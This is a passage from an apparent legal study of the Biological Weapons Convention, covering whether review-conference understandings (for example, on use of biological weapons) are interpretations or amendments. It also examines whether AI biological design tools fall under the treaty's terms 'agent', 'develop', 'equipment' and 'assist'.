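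Suppose a government has submitted no report for ten years. Article V obliges it to consult and cooperate but does not mention reports. An interpreter could find a breach only by concluding that the parties had agreed to treat an annual report as a required part of that cooperation. Such an agreement is hard to believe in, because the parties have tolerated missing reports.

Better participation would not necessarily change the answer. Nolte cites a warning by Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice in 1962, when the International Court of Justice was considering how the United Nations paid for peacekeeping. Fitzmaurice thought it "hardly possible to infer from the mere fact that Member States pay" that they accepted a legal obligation to do so in every case. Nolte also notes that governments protecting people who do not qualify as refugees often treat them the same as refugees, but do not consider that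 they are applying the Refugee Convention. Similarly, a state may submit a report every April to reassure its neighbours, rather than because it thinks the law requires it.

The reports can still matter in a legal dispute. If a neighbouring state asked about an unexplained laboratory and the government refused to answer, its refusal would be the main evidence of a failure to cooperate under Article V. A ten-year gap in its reports would make an innocent explanation less convincing. A false report would be more serious, because a government that conceals a production plant in its report gives others reason to doubt that the plant has a peaceful purpose. The false report would not, however, be a separate breach of a reporting treaty.

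### Who would apply an understanding

Since the BWC has no court, other governments are usually the first to judge whether a state has respected an understanding. Their legal options depend on whether the state has broken a political promise or a legal obligation. Any government may respond to a broken political promise by cutting off aid or recalling its ambassador, because it is free to do those things anyway. A breach of law also allows an injured state to take countermeasures, which are proportionate acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending the other state's landing rights under an air services agreement. A state that suspended those rights over a missing annual report would itself be in breach, because the report is only a political commitment. A state whose neighbour had stockpiled a crop disease for use against it could invoke Article I, and cite the 1991 declaration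 to support its reading of that article.

The same distinction affects complaints to the Security Council. Under Article VI, a party may complain if it finds another party in breach of "obligations deriving from the provisions of the Convention". A complaint about plant pathogens would fit these words if the 1991 understanding correctly states what Article I means, but a complaint that a state has never named a national contact point would not. The Council is a political body whose members can vote on a complaint without explaining how they read the Convention, so even a successful complaint might produce no ruling on the understanding.

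A later review conference could clarify what an understanding means, but an accused government can block consensus on any sentence that implies its guilt. The conferences are therefore better at settling questions before a dispute than during one. The UN General Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change. This would not require the consent of the state concerned, and it is probably the most realistic way to get an authoritative legal view on a BWC understanding.

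### National courts and NRDC v. EPA

National courts might also have to consider an understanding, but they start from national law. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) shows how much that starting point matters. The case concerned the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and required developed countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, by 2005, except to the extent that the parties "decide to permit" what was necessary for critical uses.

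In 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for critical uses. The country could newly produce or import 7,659 tons of this and had to take the rest from existing stocks. The parties also decided that each country with an exemption should apply conditions they had set in 1997. These conditions permitted new production only if stocks were insufficient and required users to take all feasible steps to reduce their needs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because the agency had not reduced new production to reflect the country's large stockpile and had let non-critical users draw on that stockpile.

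The court ruled against the group, holding that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. Treating them as law would have raised serious constitutional problems, because Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international meeting. Judge Randolph gave the example of a treaty to save fuel whose members later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour; nobody would think that the agreement had changed American law. The court instead read the Protocol as creating "an ongoing international political commitment".

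The ruling concerned American courts and does not settle what the United States owed the other parties. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the decisions might be agreements on interpretation, as the EPA had described them. But it said that such agreements help only when a treaty's terms are ambiguous, and that these decisions filled gaps in the treaty instead of interpreting its language. The first point is hard to square with Article 31(3), which applies whether or not the text is ambiguous. The second is more persuasive, though the Protocol expressly left the parties to decide on exemptions, a power that BWC review conferences lack.

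The court also noted that the parties had met again after the EPA issued its rule and had not reprimanded the United States. It inferred that they meant to enforce the decisions only through negotiation. Their silence is weak evidence for this, since governments have many reasons to avoid a quarrel. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, questions whether such decisions are only political commitments and describes the case as having far greater implications than the one fellow bloggers had picked as case of the month.

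Judge Edwards agreed with the result but wrote separately to stress how limited the holding was. He contrasted the case with *Day v. Trans World Airlines* (1975), in which passengers were injured in a terrorist attack while waiting to board a flight. The court had to decide whether they were already "embarking" under the Warsaw Convention on air travel. It treated a later agreement among the world's major airlines as "decisive evidence" of what the treaty's parties now expected. Later judges criticised that decision as too generous to passengers, but it shows that an American court may use a later agreement to interpret a disputed word.

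On this reasoning, an American court could consult the statement that Article I covers plant diseases, because it explains a term in the Convention. The court would be very unlikely to enforce a call for codes of conduct. Even the statement on plant diseases would matter only if the case depended on the meaning of the Convention, and American prosecutors would normally bring charges under the federal biological weapons statute instead. Courts in countries that apply treaties directly might rely on the understandings more.

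### Ocean fertilisation and the choice of amendment

Parties that want more certainty than an interpretation provides can amend their treaty. The parties to the treaties on dumping at sea faced this choice over ocean fertilisation, which means adding nutrients to seawater so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. In 2008 they resolved that the practice fell within their treaties and that states should allow it only for legitimate scientific research. Three years later the International Maritime Organization's lawyers advised them that an interpretive resolution could count as a subsequent agreement.

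They nevertheless later adopted an amendment to the 1996 Protocol on dumping, on 18 October 2013, according to the IMO's *Marine geoengineering including ocean fertilization to be regulated under amendments*. Under the new article, parties "shall not allow" anyone to place matter in the sea for listed kinds of marine geoengineering unless the activity qualifies for a permit. A legal prohibition, backed by a permit system, thus replaces a resolution about what states should do.

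The amendment provided certainty, but it cannot enter into force until two thirds of the parties have formally accepted it (Leary 2014). Ten years after its adoption, fewer than two thirds had done so. In 2023 the Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering, which the parties had set up to study the legal questions, was drafting language for the waiting period. It had not decided whether states that had accepted the amendment "shall" or "should" refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose. Under the draft, all other states were only "strongly encouraged" to refrain. An interpretive resolution is weaker, but an interpreter can use it from the day the parties agree on it.

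Seeking an amendment may also weaken the claim that the existing text already covers the subject. Bulgaria and Cyprus tried and failed to revise the dispute rules in their investment treaty. The tribunal in *Plama v. Bulgaria* inferred from those talks that the two governments had not thought the treaty already gave investors the wider rights that one company claimed. But courts do not always draw this inference. Nolte describes a case between Qatar and Bahrain in which the two states had tried to negotiate a further agreement on taking their dispute to the International Court of Justice. The Court did not accept that their attempt proved such an agreement was necessary.

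An amendment can confirm an earlier interpretation. In 1990 the parties to the dumping convention resolved that the convention was the right body to deal with radioactive waste that ships place under the seabed. Three years later they built on that resolution by amending an annex, and the Commission treats the amendment as confirming that the resolution was a subsequent agreement. Governments that propose new treaty language on biological weapons could protect themselves by stating that they believe the current text already covers the matter.

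### How an agreed interpretation ends

The parties can replace an agreed interpretation with a different one. The Commission considers that the new agreement replaces the old one from the date it comes into existence, at least for the future. It does not think an interpretive agreement necessarily applies from the treaty's entry into force, though some writers maintain that it does because they think it reveals what the treaty always meant. The Commission also warns against assuming too readily that states have changed their interpretation, since they do not usually reinterpret treaties for short-term reasons.

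It is harder for one government to end an interpretation alone, because good faith limits its freedom to disavow the interpretation and its objection mainly weakens the evidence from later practice. That government may also accept the interpretation again later. The Commission considers agreement absent only while the parties' positions actually conflict.

In 1995, for example, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had to decide how long the treaty would last, and they extended it indefinitely. That decision was legally binding because the NPT gave the conference the power to make it. The parties also adopted a set of principles at the conference, one of which was that countries receiving new nuclear supplies should accept international inspections of all their nuclear material. No clause in the treaty gave these principles similar force.

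In 2008 the main nuclear exporters, all of them parties to the NPT, made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty and allowed inspections only at its civilian sites. Critics objected that this contradicted the 1995 principle. If the principle had been an agreed reading of the NPT's article on exports, any party that supplied India would have risked violating the treaty. The exporters evidently did not read it that way, and the word "should" in the principle made their position easier to defend. The Commission regards such discordant practice as a sign that states did not intend an agreement on interpretation.

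In 2000 the NPT conference agreed on 13 practical steps towards nuclear disarmament, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals and a call to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002 and told later NPT meetings that it no longer supported all of the steps. The 2005 conference failed to agree on any substantive text. But in 2010 all the parties, including the United States, reaffirmed the undertaking to eliminate nuclear arsenals. The American change of position weakened the 13 steps but did not cancel them, and the parties could revive the part they still wanted.

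The NPT parties adopted the 64-point action plan in their 2010 final document by consensus, but they published the article-by-article review as the president's own account of the discussions. The plan is therefore a political commitment by all of them, but the review cannot be their agreed interpretation of the treaty. The BWC parties adopted their article-by-article declarations in 2016, as in earlier years, so the BWC understandings have a better claim to be interpretations than the 2010 NPT review.

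Suppose a government announced before the next BWC conference that it no longer accepted the statement on open-air release of pathogens. It could veto any attempt to repeat the statement in 2027, but the existing understanding would remain. Other parties could still cite it against a test the government had carried out before the announcement. They could also cite it against later tests, though the government would then have a better argument that the parties no longer agreed. If several other governments also rejected the statement, or began similar tests without protest from other parties, the understanding would gradually lose its value as evidence of what Article I means.

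## Where interpretation ends and amendment begins

An amendment to the BWC binds only the states that accept it, while an agreed interpretation takes effect without ratification and can apply to every party. A government that dislikes a new understanding can therefore argue that it is an amendment presented as an interpretation. If the government is right, the understanding adds nothing to its legal obligations, however many delegations supported it.

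### Amendment under Article XI

Any party may propose an amendment. According to NTI, an amendment enters into force for the parties that have accepted it once they form a majority of all parties, and for each remaining party only when that party accepts it. With 189 parties today, 95 acceptances would be enough. The other 94 states would keep their old obligations, so the same act could be lawful for some parties and unlawful for others.

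This possibility seems to have worried the parties. In the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996), they said that states should in principle apply Article XI in such a way "as not to affect the universality of the Convention". They repeated the sentence in 2006 and 2011. Only acceptance by every party could guarantee that result, so in practice the sentence discourages amendments, and the parties have never adopted one.

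### Changing a treaty informally

Parties do not always need a formal procedure to amend a treaty. Under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention, they may do so by agreement, and the agreement need not take the same form as the treaty. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to follow certain procedures before building pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina. The two states later recorded an "understanding" in the minutes of their joint river commission. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that they could depart from the treaty's procedures by an appropriate agreement, whatever they called it, but found that this understanding had not met the conditions for doing so.

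The informality of a BWC declaration does not prove that it is only an interpretation. The International Law Commission knows of no formal criteria that separate interpretive agreements from amending ones, apart from those in Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and in the treaty concerned. Under the Commission's Conclusion 7, parties who agree on something are presumed to be interpreting their treaty, not changing it. The possibility of amending a treaty through practice alone, according to the same conclusion, "has not been generally recognized".

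The presumption against amendment helps a government that defends an understanding, because its opponent must show that the parties changed the treaty. But if the understanding does not fit the text, the government cannot easily argue instead that the parties informally amended the treaty, because nobody may presume an informal amendment.

The Commission once supported letting the parties' practice modify a treaty, and its 1966 draft of the Vienna Convention included an article allowing this. Governments deleted the article by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Many scholars think the deletion left the question open and that customary law still allows such changes.

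International courts have mostly avoided saying that the parties' practice has modified a treaty. In a boundary case between Cameroon and Nigeria, the International Court of Justice said that a change of this kind "cannot be wholly precluded as a possibility in law", but it has never expressly found one. It prefers to interpret the treaty's words broadly. The UN Charter, for example, requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members, and in 1971 the Court accepted the long-standing practice of treating an abstention as compatible with that requirement. Some scholars regard this as a modification, although the Court did not call it one.

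The European Court of Human Rights has gone furthest in treating states' later practice as amendment. The European Convention on Human Rights originally allowed the death penalty. In *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the Court noted that all but two member states had signed a protocol abolishing it in all circumstances, and that all but three of the signatories had ratified the protocol. The Court found these figures, together with a consistent moratorium on executions, "strongly indicative" that the states had amended the original article. The case is a poor precedent for BWC declarations because most of the evidence was formal ratifications. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, by contrast, rejects any interpretation that would modify an obligation, perhaps because WTO rules forbid rulings that add to or reduce members' obligations.

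One argument for allowing informal change is that the parties control their treaty. If they all agree to a change, it is hard to say whom they have wronged by skipping the formal procedure. International law is also less formalist than most national law, and a treaty meant to last forever could become obsolete if it can be changed only by a procedure that nobody uses.

One objection to informal amendment is that it would circumvent the clauses states write to control how a treaty changes. It would also make treaties less stable, because no one could be sure when a practice had become a new rule. The International Law Commission thinks the concern about circumvention has gained weight since the 1960s, as has an objection based on national constitutions. In many countries, the government needs parliament's approval to join a treaty, and that approval would mean much less if diplomats could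 later rewrite the treaty by consensus.

An opposition group in Germany's parliament argued before the Constitutional Court that the government needed parliament's consent to NATO's 1999 strategic concept, because the concept had changed the alliance's founding treaty. In 2001 the Court held that the concept had developed the treaty without amending it, so the government did not need consent. The ruling gives governments a strong incentive to describe new texts as interpretations.

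The objections are especially strong for the BWC because proof that all the parties agree depends partly on the silence of states that did not attend the review conferences. A state's silence can be reasonable evidence that it shares an interpretation of words it has already accepted, but much weaker evidence that it has taken on a new obligation, since under Article XI an amendment does not bind a state that does nothing.

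The International Law Commission finds that courts and governments allow parties "a rather wide scope" to interpret their treaties by agreement, sometimes beyond the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Terms whose meaning can evolve

Applying a treaty in a new way does not change it if the parties originally chose a word whose meaning could develop. Under Conclusion 8, subsequent agreements and practice may help to show whether they chose such a word. The Commission expresses no general preference between a word's original meaning and its present one. In the cases it reviews, courts have tended to keep the original meaning of specific terms, such as the "mouth" of a river, and to let the meaning of general terms evolve. They also consider whether the parties meant the treaty to last.

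In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009), the Court applied both tests to the word "comercio". An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua the San Juan River but gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate it for purposes of commerce. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word meant trade in goods, which would exclude boats carrying tourists. The Court presumed that the parties had intended the meaning to evolve, because the word was generic and the treaty was meant to last. It therefore held that commerce now included carrying paying passengers.

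Judge Skotnikov rejected that reasoning but reached the same result by relying on the states' practice. Tourists had travelled on the river for at least a decade, and Nicaragua had allowed the traffic without protest. His approach requires evidence of what both states did, whereas the majority's requires only a generic term in a treaty of continuing duration.

The BWC easily passes the duration test. Article XIII gives it unlimited duration, and in 2006 the parties reaffirmed that it "applies at all times". Whether it passes the other test depends on the word being interpreted.

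"Agents" is clearly a generic term, since Article I covers "microbial or other biological agents" whatever their origin or method of production. The parties have read it this way since the early conferences. Pearson, in *The Fifth BTWC Review Conference*, quotes their 1986 statement that the Convention covers toxins' "synthetically produced analogues". A virus assembled from synthetic DNA is an agent, although nobody could have made one in 1972. But the adjective "biological" limits the class, so a purely synthetic nerve gas does not come within it just because weapons experts now worry about it more.

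"Develop" covers any method. A state that once bred dangerous strains in flasks and now edits their genes is still developing them. The word is less clear about how early in a project development begins, which matters particularly when all the work so far exists as software. The prohibition also applies only when a state is developing something that Article I lists, whatever method it uses.

"Equipment" is a general noun too, and it covers a sprayer mounted on a drone as well as one mounted on a 1970s aircraft. But Article I covers only equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and a fermenter produces agents rather than using them. However broadly people came to use the word "equipment", that phrase would still exclude fermenters unless the parties amended the article to remove it.

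### The 1996 understanding on use

The hardest case under the BWC is the use of biological weapons. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, otherwise acquire or retain them, but does not list their use among the prohibited acts.

A lawyer could reasonably argue that the negotiators deliberately left use out of the Convention's prohibitions. The Convention's full title also mentions development, production and stockpiling but not use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which states completed two decades later, has "use" in both its title and its list of prohibitions. A 1969 British draft of the BWC expressly banned use, but the negotiators dropped the ban. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned the use of bacteriological weapons in war, so they could leave it out of the new treaty.

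The opposing argument is that a state can hardly use a biological weapon without first making, acquiring or keeping one, and Article I bans all of those "in any circumstances". If a government lawfully holds anthrax bacteria for vaccine research and its army decides to spray them on an enemy town, the bacteria lose their peaceful justification as soon as the army keeps them for that purpose. The government is then in breach before anyone has sprayed anything. The preamble supports the same reading, because in it the parties declare that they want to exclude completely the possibility of use.

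Whether the BWC bans use matters despite the Geneva Protocol, because the Protocol applies only to war and some states joined it with reservations allowing them to retaliate in kind. A ban on use under the BWC would have neither limit. It would also make it simpler for a victim to complain to the Security Council under Article VI or seek assistance under Article VII, because the victim could point to the attack itself without having to find the stockpile the weapon came from.

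On 25 November 1996, the first day of the Fourth Review Conference, Iran's delegate said that his government had formally proposed an amendment and asked for a special agenda item, according to the BWC Review Conference's *Summary Records of Plenary Meetings* (1996). Iran wanted to add an explicit prohibition of use to both Article I and the Convention's title. The president, Sir Michael Weston of Britain, suggested adopting the agenda unchanged and holding consultations. The Committee of the Whole then took up the proposal under "other matters", according to the BWC Review Conference's *Report of the Committee of the Whole* (1996).

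Delegations disagreed about whether an explicit ban on use was necessary. An account published by FAS reports that some thought the bans on development and stockpiling already amounted to a practical ban on use, while others wanted an explicit one to avoid any confusion. The account mentions no delegation that thought the Convention allowed a party to use biological weapons. Both groups wanted the treaty to have the same result but disagreed about how clear it was.

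The parties adopted a declaration on 6 December. They reaffirmed under Article I that any use of agents or toxins by a party that is inconsistent with peaceful purposes "is effectively a violation of Article I", and under Article IV that the Convention effectively prohibits use "under all circumstances". They also stated that retaliation reservations to the Geneva Protocol were "totally incompatible" with the BWC's ban on developing, producing and keeping the weapons. The same practical logic applies here, because a state that may not possess a weapon cannot retaliate with it.

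The word "effectively" can naturally be read as describing a ban that follows from other bans, which is what the first group of delegations had argued. On that reading, it is good evidence that the parties were drawing a conclusion from Article I rather than adding "use" to the acts it prohibits. The word has still caused some unease, and a sceptic would say that delegations sure of the law would have written that use "is" a violation.

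The Fourth Review Conference in 1996 left open Iran's proposal to amend the Convention to prohibit use explicitly. It noted that the three depositaries were notifying all parties, and invited states to say whether the Convention needed an amendment "to make clear explicitly" that use is effectively prohibited. The depositaries could convene a conference to decide on the proposal if a majority of the parties wanted one. This wording protected the understanding that the Convention already prohibits use, because it presented the amendment as a clarification of existing law. Without it, a state could have cited the proposal as proof that the treaty did not yet cover use.

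In 2006 the parties dropped the reference to a possible conference. They took note of Russia's statement, as a depositary, that it had notified all parties of the proposal, and again encouraged states to send their views. In 2011 they recalled the proposal and repeated that encouragement, but mistakenly said that Iran had presented it at the Sixth Review Conference, ten years after it did. Pearson and Sims, in *The BTWC Seventh Review Conference*, call the changes to this passage "unexceptional". Iran was still mentioning its proposals at a preparatory meeting in August 2016, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project.

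Low attendance may help to explain the lack of progress. The credentials committee counted 79 participating parties in 1996, out of nearly 140. Even if all 79 had accepted the amendment, it would only just have reached a majority, and some 60 parties would have remained under the old text. It could then have been argued that use was lawful for those 60, since they had not accepted the new ban. An amendment that failed, or that only some parties accepted, might therefore have weakened the prohibition.

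In almost every realistic case, the 1996 understanding is an interpretation, because a state that uses a biological weapon has already broken Article I by possessing it. The parties repeated the understanding in 2006 and 2011. The exception would be an attacker that never possessed the agent. If an army shelled a neighbour's vaccine institute to release the pathogens stored there, it would arguably have used a biological agent as a weapon without developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining it.

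The phrase "in any way and under any circumstances" in the 1996 declaration is broad enough to cover the attack, as is the purpose stated in the preamble, but none of the verbs in Article I is. Applying the understanding to this attack would therefore do more than draw a conclusion from the text, and the attacker's lawyers could fairly call it an amendment. A court that allowed parties the wide scope the Commission describes might still accept it as an interpretation. The uncertainty affects only this unusual kind of attack, which might violate the Geneva Protocol and other laws of war anyway.

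### Radioactive waste under the seabed

The parties to the 1972 London Dumping Convention faced a similar gap. The convention regulates the deliberate disposal of waste "at sea", and in the 1980s governments were studying whether ships could bury radioactive waste beneath the ocean floor. One could argue that waste under the seabed is not in the sea, just as one could argue that using a weapon is not stockpiling it. In 1990 the parties adopted a resolution stating that the convention covers such burial when it is carried out from the sea, and they confirmed this in a 1993 amendment to an annex.

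The resolution had a firmer basis in the treaty text than the BWC understanding on use. A ship that lowers waste through the water is disposing of it at sea in a fairly ordinary sense, so the parties only had to settle how far a phrase in the treaty extends. The BWC parties had no such phrase in 1996 and had to reason from the bans on possession. Their conclusion was almost unavoidable, though, while a reasonable person could have read "at sea" either way.

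The absence of a confirming amendment to the BWC is not strong evidence against the 1996 understanding, because the BWC and the dumping convention have very different amendment procedures. An amendment to an annex of the dumping convention binds every party that does not object within a set time. The BWC has no annexes, and an amendment to it binds only the states that accept it.

### A test for new understandings

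Four questions can help to decide whether a proposed understanding goes too far:

1. Which words in the treaty support the reading, and can they bear it?
2. Does the reading leave the other limits in the same article intact?
3. Would a state that had fully respected the treaty until now have to do something new?
4. Did the parties present the reading as existing law or as a change?

The second question matters most. A reading that removes a limit from the text changes what the parties agreed to, even if a word in the treaty is broad enough to support it. The third needs care because any clarification will inconvenience a government that had read the treaty more narrowly. A new task points to an amendment when it has no basis in an existing duty. The answer to the fourth is useful evidence, but parties cannot turn a change into an interpretation just by writing "reaffirms".

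Before the 2001 conference, Pearson warned that some of the wording suggested for the protocol then under negotiation would modify the Convention's scope, which the negotiators had no mandate to do. He recommended dealing with these subjects in the final declaration instead, as the parties had done with the use of biological weapons. But if a sentence alters the scope of Article I, moving it from a protocol to a declaration does not solve the problem, so each proposal has to be tested on its content.

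One proposal was to affirm that Article I covers pests and vectors (animals, such as mosquitoes, that carry disease). A mosquito that an army has infected and released fits the phrase "means of delivery" well, so affirming that vectors are covered counts as interpretation. Insects that only eat crops deliver nothing, so they could qualify only as a "biological agent", which is possible on a broad reading of the term but much more open to dispute.

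Another proposal was to affirm that "hostile purposes" include a government's attack on its own people, animals or crops. This is clearly interpretation rather than amendment, because Article I refers to hostile purposes "or" armed conflict, so the drafters evidently had in mind some hostile acts outside war, and nothing in the article requires the victims to be foreign.

A declaration that all work with smallpox virus violates Article I would fail the second question, because it would remove the exception for prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes, which the parties accepted as part of the ban. A declaration that every party must admit international inspectors on demand would fail the first and third. Article V requires states to consult and cooperate, which a government can do without opening its laboratories to inspectors, and no permanent inspectorate exists. States that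 wanted such inspections in the 1990s tried to negotiate a separate, legally binding protocol.

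## Whether the present text and understandings cover AI design tools

Article I names mostly physical things, but a government can own, copy or give away an AI design tool without handling anything biological. Whether the Convention covers such a tool depends on how broadly a few of its terms can be read, mainly "develop", "equipment", "assist" and "necessary measures". An understanding that gave these terms a meaning they cannot support would be an amendment, so any duty has to come from the existing text.

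### What the tools do

AI has no official definition, as the InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, noted after a trial meeting of a scientific advisory body for the Convention. Its report gives two examples of AI tools relevant to the treaty: biological design software, and large language models that can analyse vast amounts of biological data.

Design software learns patterns from large collections of known sequences and proposes new ones, such as a protein that sticks to a virus or an enzyme that tolerates heat. A general language model can explain papers, write code and run specialised programs for its user, even if it was not built for biology. People who could not operate the design software themselves may therefore be able to use it through the model.

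In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that an AI model had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked when the team made them in the laboratory. The chair of the BWC's Working Group opened its August 2026 session by mentioning recent reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature. According to CBW Events (2026), he said this showed that the convergence of AI and biology was creating new security challenges.

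The Arc Institute's work involved a tool, a design and an organism, which the law may treat differently. The tool was the trained model, and the design was a genome sequence stored as text in a file. The organism, a virus, existed only after the team had turned the sequence into DNA and grown the virus in bacteria. Most of the designs failed at that stage, so a design of this kind is an uncertain prediction about an organism.

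### Whether a digital design is an "agent"

Article I(1) limits agents and toxins by type and quantity, which suggests that it covers physical material. A state can hold too much of a toxin, but copying a sequence file does not increase the amount of pathogen it holds.

In the 1990s, the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated the failed protocol, drafted a definition of biological agents as "microorganisms [or other organisms]", natural or genetically modified, that can cause death or disease. The brackets mark words on which delegations had not agreed. Some delegations also thought that any definition of terms in Article I would amend the Convention, so the draft has little authority. Still, with or without the bracketed words, the definition would not cover a computer file, because a file is not an organism.

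A lawyer arguing that Article I covers designs could cite the understanding that it covers agents "as well as their components". A virus's sequence determines what the virus is, so one might call it the most important component. But "component" ordinarily means a physical part, which describes the DNA inside a virus much better than a record of its sequence.

There is a strong case for reading Article I broadly enough to cover DNA itself. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Convention covers DNA and RNA that companies make to order. The paper relies on the words "whatever their origin or method of production", the preamble's aim of excluding biological weapons completely, and the principle that the meaning of general terms in a treaty can evolve. It adds that international law is neutral between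 technologies, citing the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion that the laws of war apply to nuclear weapons as they do to all others.

All these arguments would apply to a virus that an AI model had designed and a laboratory had made. They are much weaker for the file containing its design, because "origin" and "method of production" describe how an existing agent came into being.

National controls also tend to cover only physical material. Alexanian and colleagues report that every state where they know DNA synthesis companies operate includes nucleic acids on its export control list. Domestically, the United States controls viral nucleic acids only if they can produce infectious virus, which its health authorities have explained means sequences that are "inherently infectious". A government that leaves most physical fragments of a virus off its list is unlikely to regard a text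 file as the virus. But countries write such lists partly for laboratory safety, so the lists are only indirect evidence of how anyone interprets Article I.

### Whether computer work can be "development"

A state can develop an agent that does not yet exist, just as a manufacturer can develop an aircraft that exists only in drawings. Article I also lists "develop" separately from "produce", and "develop" would add very little if a state broke the ban only once it had made some biological material.

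The opposing argument is that Article I does not mention research. A scientist who asks a model why one strain of influenza spreads faster than another is doing research. A government could argue that all work on a computer is research of this kind, and that development begins with the first physical sample.

In 1972 that line would have made little practical difference, because nobody could get far towards developing a new pathogen without a laboratory. If it were the right line now, a state could lawfully complete hundreds of weapon designs, store them and wait for a war. That is very hard to reconcile with a treaty meant to exclude the possibility of biological weapons completely. "Develop" is a general word in a treaty of unlimited duration, so its meaning can take account of where the work now happens.

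A line based on purpose makes more sense. Computer work becomes development when a state directs it towards a particular agent for hostile use. General study of how diseases spread would remain lawful, even if somebody could later misuse the results.

### Whether software is "equipment"

Article I(2) bans equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins" for hostile purposes or in war. Software can fall under this clause even though it is intangible, because the program that controls a military sprayer is as much a part of the equipment as the nozzle.

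A design tool fails a different part of the test because, like a fermenter, it helps someone create an agent, while the clause covers equipment for using one.

The word "designed" is another obstacle. A company that trains a model on general biological data to find medicines has not designed it for hostile purposes, even if a criminal later misuses it. In the dispute over the CIA's copy of a Soviet germ bomb, critics could point to the bomb itself, but a model is a long list of numbers, and the same numbers may help to design a vaccine or a toxin. Anyone trying to prove a hostile purpose would therefore have to rely on other evidence, such as the data a government chose for training, its instructions to staff and the unit that paid for the work.

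NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), an entry in a competition for young biosecurity specialists, argues that advances including AI are outpacing the definition of a biological weapon and creating an "accountability vacuum". It proposes expanding the Convention to cover damage to infrastructure and threats that combine biology with cyberattacks. The paper may be right that the definition omits these threats, but they are further from the wording of Article I than the design of a pathogen is, so the omission would not show that the Convention allows a state to design a pathogen for war.

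### The understanding on "other fields of science"

The parties have come closest to dealing with AI in a sentence about new science. *New Scientific and Technological Developments of Relevance to the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, 2001) describes how that sentence changed between 1980 and 1996. In 1980 the parties believed only that Article I had proved comprehensive enough "to have covered recent scientific and technological developments". In 1986 they referred to apprehensions about microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology, and to possible uses inconsistent with the Convention. They also reaffirmed that the undertaking in Article I "applies to all such developments". They kept this text in 1991 and added molecular biology and genome studies to the list in 1996.

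The phrase about other fields first appeared in 2006, when the Sixth BWC Review Conference reaffirmed that Article I "applies to all scientific and technological developments in the life sciences" and to those "in other fields of science relevant to the Convention". The parties also dropped the list and the reference to inconsistent uses. According to the United Nations compilation of proposals, India proposed an addition in 2011 that would again have recognised the possibility of misuse. But the final text on this point stayed as it was in 2006.

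Computer science is surely one of these other fields. Computing was already part of the discussion when the parties adopted the phrase. The United States covered information networks in its scientific paper for the 1996 conference, and Pearson's 2001 Prague workshop included a session on genomics and information technology.

The meaning of "applies" is less clear. On one reading, Article I binds a state whatever science it uses, so a state that develops a pathogen for war with the help of AI breaches it just as one that does so without AI would. On another reading, each new scientific development is itself subject to Article I, so an AI model could be a prohibited object, as a stock of anthrax is.

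The history favours the first reading. From 1986 to 1996, the parties said that the "undertaking" applied, meaning the promise not to develop or keep certain things. They were also responding to fears about how someone might use the new science. They shortened the sentence in 2006, but nothing in the available record from that year suggests that they wanted to add a new class of banned objects. "Applies to" also cannot mean "prohibits", because the 2006 sentence covers all developments in the life sciences, including every new vaccine.

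The 2016 version is harder to assess. Duncan (2017), a British minister, told Parliament that the parties had agreed that the prohibitions in Article I apply to scientific developments "that have no peaceful purpose". With that qualification, the sentence could sensibly refer to objects, since it would condemn only those with no legitimate use. A model that a government trained only to design weapons might then qualify. But this is a minister's summary for Parliament, and it would be rash to base a new prohibition on it. The qualification would also exempt nearly every existing tool, because nearly all of them have peaceful uses.

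The choice between the readings also affects a state's duties under Articles II and III. If a model were a prohibited object, a state could not retain it, would have to destroy or convert it under Article II, and could not transfer it to anyone under Article III. If only hostile use of the model is prohibited, none of these duties applies to the model automatically. The understanding is good authority for the view that Article I covers AI used for a banned purpose, but poor authority for the view that AI tools are themselves banned.

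### Article III and assistance

Article III forbids both transfers and assistance. The ban on transfers does little to restrict design tools, since a tool is unlikely to be an Article I item. The ban on assistance is broader because it covers any kind of help a government gives. A government that let a neighbour's weapons programme use its best model would be assisting that programme as much as if it had sent scientists.

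Article III does not state whether a government must know what it is helping. Under the general law of state responsibility, which the International Law Commission codified in 2001, a state that helps another to break the law is responsible only if it knows the circumstances. Article III seems to need a similar limit, because otherwise a government could violate it by publishing a genetics textbook. A ministry that releases a model publicly usually does not know whether a foreign weapons programme will download it. Its legal position would be much worse if the state's intelligence service had warned that a particular programme was waiting to do so.

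The 2006 understanding on export controls goes further than the article. The parties called for measures to ensure that states authorise transfers "relevant to the Convention" only when the intended use is permitted. That phrase can cover goods that Article I does not mention, and some governments already apply export controls to software. Australia's export list, which Alexanian and colleagues cite, has an entry for programs that run DNA synthesis machines and can design and build working genetic elements from digital data.

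That is evidence that a state may control design software to carry out Article III, but not that every state must. The Australian entry covers software for a particular kind of machine, and export lists of this type generally exempt software already in the public domain. Alexanian and colleagues also cite a 2022 UN review which found that only 40 per cent of UN members had export control lists for biological materials.

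### Article IV and necessary measures

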